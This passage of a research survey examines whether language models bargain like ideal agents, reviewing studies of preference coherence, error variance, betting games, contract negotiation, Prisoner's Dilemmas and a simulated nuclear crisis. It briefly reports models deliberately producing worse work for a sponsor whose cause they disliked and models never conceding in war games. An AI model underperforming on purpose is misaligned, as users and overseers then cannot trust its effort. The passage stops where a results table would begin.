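A fitted ranking covers only the outcomes on the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether it extends to slightly different ones. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying the one feature that made the outcome worth choosing. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

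Each original outcome and each comparison outcome give a series of seven win rates, so there are 3,000 series for each model. The score is the percentage of series that never fall as the versions improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, in ascending order of size, scored as follows:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
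| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered helped every time, but the largest model did worse than the middle one with or without reasoning. The smallest model with reasoning beat both larger ones without it.

The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, but a flat series passes, so a model that never chose any of the seven versions would score 100 per cent. Another language model wrote the versions and a third helped to check their order, so some failures may reflect different judgements of which version is better. These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing the same model with and without reasoning.

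Of all the tests of preferences, this one is the most relevant to bargaining. A has to find out how little B will accept, usually by raising its offer until B agrees. If B might accept 35 and then refuse 38, A can't learn B's limit this way, and B may not have a limit at all.

### More than one set of preferences

*Utility Engineering* and its successors treat inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they were, and people by which one a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every possible pair in four wordings, with the two items in both orders.

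Chawla and colleagues tested models for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if a model chooses X over Y 70 per cent of the time, and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. Choices based on a single ranking obey the rule if the same kind of random noise affects every item. In nearly all cases, the models broke the rule far more than such noise could explain, and the violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

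The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* can account for some violations of the rule, because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle in a model's majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles too. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

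Researchers propose that a model behaves like a committee whose members each have a consistent ranking, with different members answering on different occasions. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the researchers measured an effective number of rankings of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for a crowd of human respondents, though in simulated data the method was reliable only up to four. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had exactly one on the car dilemmas but about three on jokes.

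For a bargainer, this is much like facing an opponent of unknown type. Suppose that B will accept anything above 30 with 70 per cent probability, and otherwise insists on 45. A can demand 55 and be sure of a deal, or demand just under 70 and expect about 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64, where 50 is A's payoff from a fight. An ideal A makes the higher demand and accepts the 30 per cent risk of a fight. If B's type were ordinary private information, B could remove that risk by proving which type it is. Here B may have no fixed type to prove, because which ranking it will use for its next answer isn't settled until it answers.

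In studies of economic choices, language models are consistent by some measures but not others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios. They scored from 0.957 (Qwen 3 8B) to a perfect 1.000 (Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models) on transitivity. But the models failed a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is closely related to Nash's third condition. An opponent could exploit this by adding an offer that nobody would take in order to make another offer look better.

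An AI system that bargains for a person also has to judge what that person wants, and its judgements may be inconsistent even if its own preferences aren't. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for items and how much they would pay to swap one item for another, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Suppose a model judges that its client values a desk at 100 and a chair at 70, but would pay 45 to swap the chair for the desk. A trader could take 45 for the swap, buy the desk back for 100 and sell the chair back for 70. The client would then have the same chair and 15 less in cash.

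### Whether the preferences affect anything

In most of these experiments, the model's choices have no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) addressed this by making 20 models from ten developers carry out whichever task they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models chose which of two Quora questions to answer, and in another, which of two professional tasks to start.

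More capable models again produced fewer cycles. This is the best support for the first premise since *Utility Engineering*, because it comes from newer models, different choices and a separate measure of capability. Part of the trend may come from position bias, which was large in several models. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from their estimates of preference strength, but cycles have to be counted from the raw choices, which still contain it.

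The trend is compatible with the GPT-5.4 results. A comparison that starts with a weak model from 2024 covers a far wider range of ability than a comparison of three models from one family. Greater capability could remove most inconsistency over that wider range and still not predict which of two strong models is more consistent.

Some of the preferences were not deliberately trained. Models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than long versions of creative ones, and this aversion grew with capability. If it carried over to bargaining, it would work like impatience, which lowers a party's share in Rubinstein's model. A theorist who assumed that the agent cared only about the size of its share would then overestimate that share.

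Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for effects of models' preferences beyond their choices. They fitted utilities for seven models using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

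In blind comparisons, a panel of AI judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since what they produced when simply told to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful.

The models may have given the sponsor's promise little weight because they recognised an artificial set-up. But if the result holds more widely, it weakens the link between utility and threats, because deterrence assumes that an agent will work to avoid the outcomes it ranks lowest. Accepting or refusing an offer is more like the choices Zhou and Ackerman used to fit the utilities, so the utilities may predict that decision better than they predict how hard an agent would prepare for a fight.

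### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Preferences are only one part of the ideal. An ideal bargainer also reasons without error, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what kind of errors models make. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

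The score, which is variance as a share of total error, can rise while a model improves. Suppose the true chance that A would win a fight is 60 per cent, and two models estimate it repeatedly. The smaller model gives 66 and 74 equally often. Its average is 70, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance of 16 is 14 per cent of a total error of 116. The larger model gives 59 and 65 equally often. Its squared bias is 4, and its variance of 9 is 69 per cent of a total error of 13. The larger model has less bias and less variance, but its score is higher because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

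Suppose each model bargains on A's behalf and B offers 52. The smaller model always overrates the fight, valuing it at 56 or 64, so it always refuses. The larger model values the fight at 49 or 55, so it accepts half the time. It is closer to the ideal and starts fewer fights, but B can no longer predict whether it will accept.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest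 questions was noisy.

They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that a model learns what the goal is sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. These results suggest that mistakes will vary most in long, difficult and unfamiliar situations, such as a crisis between two powerful AI systems.

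Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more coherent in one study, while longer reasoning went with less coherence in this one, but the two studies varied different things. Hägele and colleagues found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models. Error-incoherence was higher in a model's longer attempts when they compared them with its shorter attempts at the same question, under the same budget. The length may not cause the incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong.

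Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging nine estimates from the larger model in the example would cut its total error from 13 to 5. They warn that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again. But the agent could consult many copies of itself before an irreversible step such as an attack, so a careful developer could remove much of the unpredictability from the most important decisions.

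None of this measures whether a model has stable preferences. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known right answer, and a negotiation has no right answer until we specify what the agent wants and what it expects of its opponent. Variance is also not always a mistake, since an ideal player of matching pennies has to be unpredictable. Researchers could run one negotiation many times and measure how much a model's demands vary, but they would need further evidence to call the variation a mistake.

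### Scores for rationality and views on decision theory

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, built a broad benchmark with criteria for rationality drawn from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of groups. They gave models standard questionnaires, reasoning problems and games, and compared the scores with those of people. Some of the questionnaires measure only how models describe themselves, and the models rated themselves as more rational than people rated themselves.

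The tested models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Google's text-bison, are now old. Larger models generally scored higher, and the better ones beat people on many reasoning tasks. But in game theory most models, including GPT-4, scored below the human level of 0.72. Only text-bison exceeded it, with 0.78, and the smallest model scored 0.36.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the benchmark rates a model as more rational the more it defects, even if the model wants the highest total for both players. A rising score could therefore mean that models are reasoning better or that they are becoming more selfish, which would have very different implications for predicting conflict. The benchmark's section on groups gives higher marks for cooperation, and almost all the models did better than people in that section.

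Consistency tests also don't reveal an agent's decision theory, since a causal and an evidential agent can both be coherent. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) measured it directly in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. In these problems, an agent's choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, as in the dilemma between two copies. Some of the questions have undisputed answers, such as those that ask what a given theory recommends. Others ask what the agent should do, which decision theorists disagree about.

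Models at the time differed a good deal in their attitudes, but each was fairly consistent across types of question. Those that did better on the questions with undisputed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory. If capability caused this preference, near-copies of advanced systems would cooperate more easily and might be more willing to wait in a commitment race.

But a correlation among models from 2024 could also come from what their developers trained them on. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a newer model shifted in the opposite direction, towards causal decision theory, after reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas between copies.

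## Controlled games between language models

Games test how a model reasons about an opponent, which asking it to choose between two outcomes doesn't. Theorists have worked out how ideal players would play many games, so researchers can measure how far a model's play is from that ideal. More capable models come clearly closer to it in betting games, but capability predicts much less in games where players can either cooperate or take advantage of each other. In those games, it is often unclear what an ideal player would do.

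### Betting games that no model had seen

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (*GENSTRAT*, 2026) built a program that invents betting games for two players. In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, bets in up to two rounds, and can peek at one of the opponent's cards at the risk of paying a chip. A model reads the rulebook and picks each move from a menu. Since the games are new, a model can't have memorised their solutions. Twelve models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 single-deal matches, and each model played both seats.

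Newer and larger models generally did better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above average, and Meta's much older Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below. The gap between strong and weak models was widest in games where the best move depends on what happens later in the deal. Shadarevian and colleagues also predicted each model's strength in ten further games before anyone had played them, and the predicted ranking was almost exactly right.

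Shadarevian and colleagues could solve 27 of the 50 games, and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five most advanced models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. They also scored individual moves by how many chips each gave up compared with the best move, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. The weakest models chose a move that gave up nothing 89 per cent of the time in the easiest games and 69 per cent of the time in the hardest games the researchers could score. For the most advanced models, the figures were 98 and 93 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's overall figure was 99.1 per cent.

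This is strong support for the convergence argument, but these games are the easiest case for the theory. They are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, so a player who follows it doesn't need to predict the opponent. All equilibria also give a player the same average result, so it doesn't matter which one the players expect. In most bargaining problems, a player has to predict the opponent, and the choice of equilibrium matters a lot. Most of the 23 games that Shadarevian and colleagues left unsolved were too large to solve on one machine, and they include most of the hardest games.

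A player can also break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even against someone who tosses a coin, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the habit. Shadarevian and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in all the models. When they repeated a prompt ten times in situations where an ideal player would randomise, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer. An opponent who knew this could have gained little, about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra if Astra had otherwise played perfectly. In a dispute where one side decides where to attack and the other where to defend, the same predictability could be much more damaging.

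A nearly ideal player can do well or badly against an opponent who isn't, as one small card game shows. The game uses a jack, a queen and a king, and a rule reveals who holds the queen. The other player has the king or the jack, and a bet with the jack is a bluff. In equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out. But the other models hardly ever bluffed, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding the queen. Astra bluffed against Llama, which always called, and lost six chips each time.

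If Astra bluffed exactly as often as the equilibrium requires, its winnings from Llama with the king would make up for the failed bluffs. But a player who knew that Llama always called would never have bluffed, and would have won more. Astra's reasoning was correct for an ideal opponent, but Llama wasn't one. Astra was 0.95 chips per game below the average on this game, although it was the best player overall.

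### A contract negotiation

Shadarevian and colleagues used the same software to build a negotiation over a contract with four issues. Each side knows only its own values, and the two can exchange non-binding messages. They can also write warranties into the contract and put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have done what they agreed. Ten models played 36 pairs of negotiations, swapping sides for the second negotiation in each pair.

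Models that were better at betting also tended to earn more from their deals. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 did clearly best and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 did clearly worst. The six models in between were nearly level. DeepSeek V3.1, which had been below average at betting, did as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

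Some models accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. In the running example, B would make this mistake by accepting 20 when a fight is worth 30 to it. With one exception, the models that made this mistake were among the five weaker ones. Greater capability therefore seems to remove one of the most obvious bargaining errors. Without that improvement, the disagreement point would be of little use in predicting what a model will accept.

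Capability was less closely related to the total value that a model's deals created for both sides, which had a correlation of only 0.54 with the betting ranking. With ten models, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in ten. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that ideal bargainers with private information also miss some worthwhile deals, so lost value doesn't by itself show that a model reasoned badly. Testing for bad reasoning would require comparing two strong models' results with the best that any procedure could achieve given what each side knew. Earning more than a weak opponent shows skill, but the theory's main predictions are about two skilled bargainers facing each other.

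### Agreement on competition, disagreement on cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models in standard games. In 51,906 trials, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Affonso found that the models behaved much alike in competitive and coordination games. Their coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, and their competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38. They also came close to the theoretical solution in some games, such as auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder should bid exactly what the object is worth to them. Affonso suggests that models learn this competence from the mathematical and logical texts that all developers train them on.

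But models can resemble each other without being close to the ideal. In Chicken, for example, 20 of the 25 models chose the risky option less than 9 per cent of the time. This shared caution prevents crashes, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to swerve does better by driving straight. An aggressive newcomer could take advantage of all the cautious models.

In Nash's demand game, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the prize. Two players who make such demands will never demand more than the whole prize between them, but they will leave 18 to 36 per cent of it unclaimed. Ideal bargainers who know which equilibrium they are in might demand 50 per cent each, or 60 and 40, and would leave nothing unclaimed.

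The games also provide little evidence on whether more capable models play closer to the theory, because the cheap models scored about as well as the expensive ones on coordination, competition and depth of strategic reasoning. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the large differences in *GENSTRAT*. One explanation is that the standard games are too easy, or too familiar, to separate strong players from weak ones.

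The share of cooperative choices varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, across ten games in which each player can gain at the others' expense. Affonso cites an average of about 37 per cent for people in Prisoner's Dilemmas played once.

Affonso concludes that the best predictor of how much a model cooperates is who developed it. Anthropic's four most advanced models do cooperate at similar rates, between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent, so the developer is a poor predictor for models from these two companies. In the betting games, where cooperation is impossible, Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar ability agreed on their moves more often than other models did, but models from the same developer did not.

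### What a cooperation rate measures

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, ideal players who care only about their own points should always defect, according to the standard argument that works back from the last round. GPT-5 Nano came closest to always defecting, but it is one of the smaller models in the study. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so a low cooperation rate is not necessarily a sign of rationality.

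Constant defection is also often a bad way to earn points. Many of the trials pitted a model against a simple program such as tit-for-tat. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a ten-round game against tit-for-tat gives these results:

| Plan | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 14 |
| Cooperate in every round | 30 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 |

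The models weren't told what kind of opponent they faced. But as in the earlier 100-round example, a player can limit its risk by cooperating only until the other side defects, and defecting in the last round anyway. If the only other possibility is an opponent who always defects, this plan beats constant defection over ten rounds whenever the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is above 1 in 19. A self-interested player with reasonable doubts about its opponent would therefore usually start by cooperating. (Against an opponent that always cooperates, defecting throughout is best and earns 50 points.)

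Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the best plan against tit-for-tat. It cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts for a player who builds a reputation and then exploits it. The older GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Its cooperation rate fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent, so defecting at the end doesn't require one of the latest models.

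Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time in the tenth and last round, when the opponent could no longer respond. People do so about 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated nearly as often as the others overall, but its cooperation rate dropped from 61 per cent in round nine to 32 per cent in round ten.

Affonso thinks the models that continue to cooperate may value cooperation for its own sake, but admits that they may instead fail to reason backwards from the end. Cooperating in the last round is a mistake only if the model cares solely about its own points. A player that wanted the highest combined score would cooperate whatever the opponent did, even in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent after the opponent had defected.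 This rules out that goal and looks more like a preference for treating others as they treat you, or a habit of playing tit-for-tat without considering how many rounds are left.

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model to maximise only its own points. If it then defected in the last round, it had understood the game but had been pursuing a different goal. If it still cooperated, poor reasoning would be a more likely cause. Affonso planned to vary the goals in the prompts but did not do so on a large scale.

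Another problem with comparing the small and large models is that they faced different opponents. Affonso tested 16 mostly small models against each other and against fixed programs, with five trials for each combination. The nine larger models played only the fixed programs, with one trial each. If a model copies its opponent, its cooperation rate partly measures how often the opponent cooperates.

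Differences between opponents could account for nearly half the gap in cooperation between Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku's opponents cooperated about half the time, while Opus's cooperated 72 per cent of the time. From the second round on, Haiku cooperated in about 37 per cent of rounds and Opus in 68 per cent. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's, and had responded to cooperation and defection as it did before, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time. This calculation may overcorrect, because a cooperative player gets more cooperation in return, so the models may have caused some of the difference between their opponents. Opponents do not explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after they had cooperated.

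### Generations that move in opposite directions

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next and rose in Google's. The trends are clear among the small models but not among the large ones:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, older models first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini models | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, large models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
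| Google, Flash models | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro models | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

These shifts make AI behaviour hard to predict from the theory alone. As both lines became more capable, OpenAI's Mini models moved towards constant defection while Google's Flash models moved away from it. If greater capability brought models closer to the play the theory predicts, both lines should have moved in the same direction, or at least become stable. A theorist can describe each model's play afterwards by assigning it suitable preferences, but predicting that play would have required knowing those preferences beforehand.

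The shifts are an equally serious problem for anyone who hopes that measurements of present models will hold for later ones. Anyone who expected GPT-5 Mini to behave like its predecessor, GPT-4o Mini, would have been wrong. A finding about what caused the change would be more durable, for example that a certain kind of training reward makes models less cooperative. Affonso's data can't identify the cause, because the models differ in many ways. To test whether the reward is responsible, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different rewards and compare them.

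### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, might cooperate less than other models, either because they notice that defecting earns them more or because their training has taught them to pursue the score. A public-goods game can test this. In one of Affonso's versions, four players each have ten tokens and decide how many to contribute to a common pot. Each contributed token gives every player half a token, so the group receives two tokens but the contributor ends up half a token worse off. Ideally rational players who want only tokens for themselves contribute nothing.

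Affonso's data include three pairs of models with and without reasoning. Their rates cover all ten cooperation games, of which three are public-goods games:

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Reasoning improved the models' scores for strategic depth in all three pairs, but the first two pairs cooperated about as much with it as without it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its counterpart. Reasoning about a social dilemma didn't automatically make these models more selfish, although these results are averages across games, so cooperation could have fallen in the public-goods games if it rose in the others.

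*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), an earlier study, reports a different result for the same DeepSeek models. It gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 the instructions from an experiment on people, which included a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, while DeepSeek V3 cooperated 12.5 per cent of the time. But Claude 3.7, which also reasoned before answering, cooperated 25 per cent of the time.

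The most useful part of this study compares two descriptions of the same game. Some models were told that the game would last exactly one round, and others that it would continue after each round with probability 0, which is equivalent.

| Model | Cooperation, "one round" | Cooperation, "continues with probability 0" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% |
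| o1 | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% |

Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5 per cent of the time under one description of the game and always under the other. The possible outcomes were identical, so a player with consistent preferences, even one with an unusual goal, should have chosen the same way in both. People cooperated about 10 per cent of the time in each. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to wording about the future, whether or not the game had one. Each percentage comes from only 32 choices, but the difference for Claude 3.5 is much too large to be chance.

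By this test, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to the ideal than Claude 3.7, although all three could reason at length. But being closer to the ideal did not always help them score well. When the game continued with probability 0.75 after each round, o1 cooperated 4.3 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 0.8 per cent. In this version, two cooperators get 65 points each per round, two defectors get 35 each, and a lone defector gets 100. A game lasts four rounds on average, so if each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, each expects 260 points. A player who defects at the start expects 100 points followed by three rounds at 35, or 205, so neither gains by defecting.

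Cooperation and constant defection are therefore both equilibria here, so the theory allows two ideal players to do either. Constant defection gives each player an average of only 140 points. People cooperated 38 per cent of the time in this version, more often than the two reasoning models did.

### Agreeing without talking

People often choose between equilibria by looking for an option that stands out. When two people can win a prize by independently naming the same number from 1 to 100, they tend to name 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. Focal points could help two AI systems avoid incompatible demands if the same options stand out to both.

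*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones when they had to coordinate. People often relied on shared culture, while models tended to choose the option in the middle. The models reached the human level when they were asked for the answer most culturally relevant to people.

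Models coordinated more easily with models from their own family than with models from other families. This suggests that copies of one system could settle on an equilibrium that two rival companies' systems would miss, even if all of them reasoned equally well.

In the part of the study closest to bargaining, two players independently assign each of several disks on a board to themselves or to the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Any division without a disputed disk is an equilibrium, so a board with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria. A natural focal point is to give each disk to the nearest player.

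Aharon and colleagues had two of OpenAI's open-weight models play against the recorded choices of students. The smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, earned an average of 28.47, and the students earned 18.81. The larger model, with 120 billion, earned 28.53, and the students earned 32.03. The larger model bargained better in that it caused fewer disputes, but almost all of the benefit went to the students.

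In the contract negotiation, by contrast, stronger models got more for themselves. These findings are compatible because a bargainer can be good at finding agreements, at claiming a large share, or at both, so knowing that AI systems will get "better at bargaining" isn't enough to predict who will gain. Telling the smaller model to be greedy didn't help it either. Greed led to more disputes, which lowered the model's average to 25.25 and the students' to 15.00.

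Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference. Their own payoff, averaged over the two model sizes, was 28.20 with little reasoning and 28.98 with a lot, while the students' payoff hardly changed. On the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, more reasoning sometimes made coordination worse. The larger model would write an elaborate argument and then choose, for instance, the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list.

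This is less surprising in light of the theory. When two equilibria are equally sensible, a player can reason perfectly and still not know which one the other expects. What helps is knowing what stands out to the other player, and the larger model may simply have known more about that. (With only two models from one family in the comparison, size may also not be the cause.)

### Adjusting to an opponent

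An ideal player also learns its opponent's habits and exploits them. Zheng and colleagues tested this with rock-paper-scissors. Over 50 rounds, each model played against two simple programs with different habits, which each program followed 80 per cent of the time after a win or a loss.

After a win, program 1 usually repeated its move, while program 2 usually switched to the move that its last one beats. People beat both programs. On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than program 1 but 6.4 fewer than program 2. DeepSeek-R1 won 20 fewer rounds than program 2, and o1 won 6 fewer.

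The models' habits explain this pattern. After a loss, many of them usually switched to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that loses to rock with scissors switches to paper. Program 1 plays rock again, so the model wins. Program 2 switches to scissors, so the model loses again, and it can lose the same way in the next round. The models did well against program 1 because a fixed habit happened to suit it, although they appeared to have learned to beat it. They kept the habit when it stopped working.

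These models are now old, and *GENSTRAT* offers newer evidence. Shadarevian and colleagues had models write strategy programs for the betting games and then had other models play against those programs. For five games, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible responses and scored them as 1 and 0, though luck can push a score slightly above 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the opponent's program and 0.81 when it couldn't. Llama scored 0.53 either way.

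The current models in this test therefore took full advantage of an opponent whose program they could read. This is encouraging for theories in which agents inspect each other's source code, but these programs were short and came with a plain-language description, so they were much easier to understand than a rival neural network. Each match also lasted only one deal, so a model facing a hidden program had almost no chance to learn how it bargained. The matches don't show whether current models still have the rigidity that Zheng and colleagues found.

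### What these games leave out

Most of the games in Affonso's study are classics that are discussed extensively in the models' training data. Affonso gave the options neutral names such as J and F and shuffled their order, so a model can't simply choose the word "cooperate". But it can still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma by its payoffs and recall that the textbook solution is to defect in the last round. Playing a known solution correctly is weak evidence that the model could find the solution to an unfamiliar dispute. *GENSTRAT* largely avoids this problem, so its results are more convincing than a good score in a famous game.

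The stakes in these studies are also low. Players earn points or chips that they can't spend, and a model loses nothing when it crashes in Chicken. A model that nearly always swerves in such a game might do the same in a real confrontation, or it might only be giving the answer that sounds responsible. Crisis simulations and marketplaces give models more realistic roles, but these settings have no known solution to compare the models' play with.

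The most important thing these games leave out, for theories of conflict, is binding commitment. Many of the theory's results, good and bad, depend on whether agents can make promises and threats that they can't take back. The players in Affonso's version of Chicken can't bind themselves in advance to not swerving. The escrow and warranties in the contract negotiation help enforce a deal that both sides have accepted, but they don't let a bargainer commit to a demand beforehand. A model could therefore do very well in all of these games without having to decide whether to commit to a demand before its opponent does.

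## Negotiations in open-ended and real settings

Nobody has worked out the right moves for a nuclear crisis or a second-hand market. Researchers can still compare a language model with an ideal bargainer in such settings, but they first have to decide what the model was trying to get, which is hardest in the study with the most dramatic results.

### Leaders who never concede

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then simultaneously chose their actual action. They had 30 options, ordered from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough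 lead won the game outright.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest of them a symbolic gesture, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for limited nuclear use, but two of the higher rungs are threats, so a weapon was not necessarily used in all 20. Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 27 per cent of 285 cases where a model made a conditional threat ("if you do this, we will do that").

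An ideal player who wanted only to win would also have conceded little, even though these results look like a disastrous failure to bargain. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. A player could propose a ceasefire, but agreeing on one couldn't end the game. Payne's scoring had no equivalent of the 20 that A and B can share in the running example if they avoid a fight. A model would have had a reason to settle only if it cared about the imaginary war itself, and the prompts discouraged settling. One scenario included a warning that allies would defect if their leader appeared weak.

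So the lack of concessions is weak evidence that these models would pass up a deal better for both sides. The low success rate of threats is also hard to interpret, because the players couldn't bind themselves to carry out a threat and each saw the other's announcement only after both had moved.

Payne's simulation raises doubts about how far results from simple games carry over. Its models almost always pressed on, whereas most models in Affonso's version of Chicken almost always took the cautious option. The payoffs differ, since a crash in Chicken is the worst outcome for both drivers, while Payne's rules reward the side that goes further. But someone who had seen only the Chicken results would have expected much more caution from a model playing a president.

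### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns at most. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were these:

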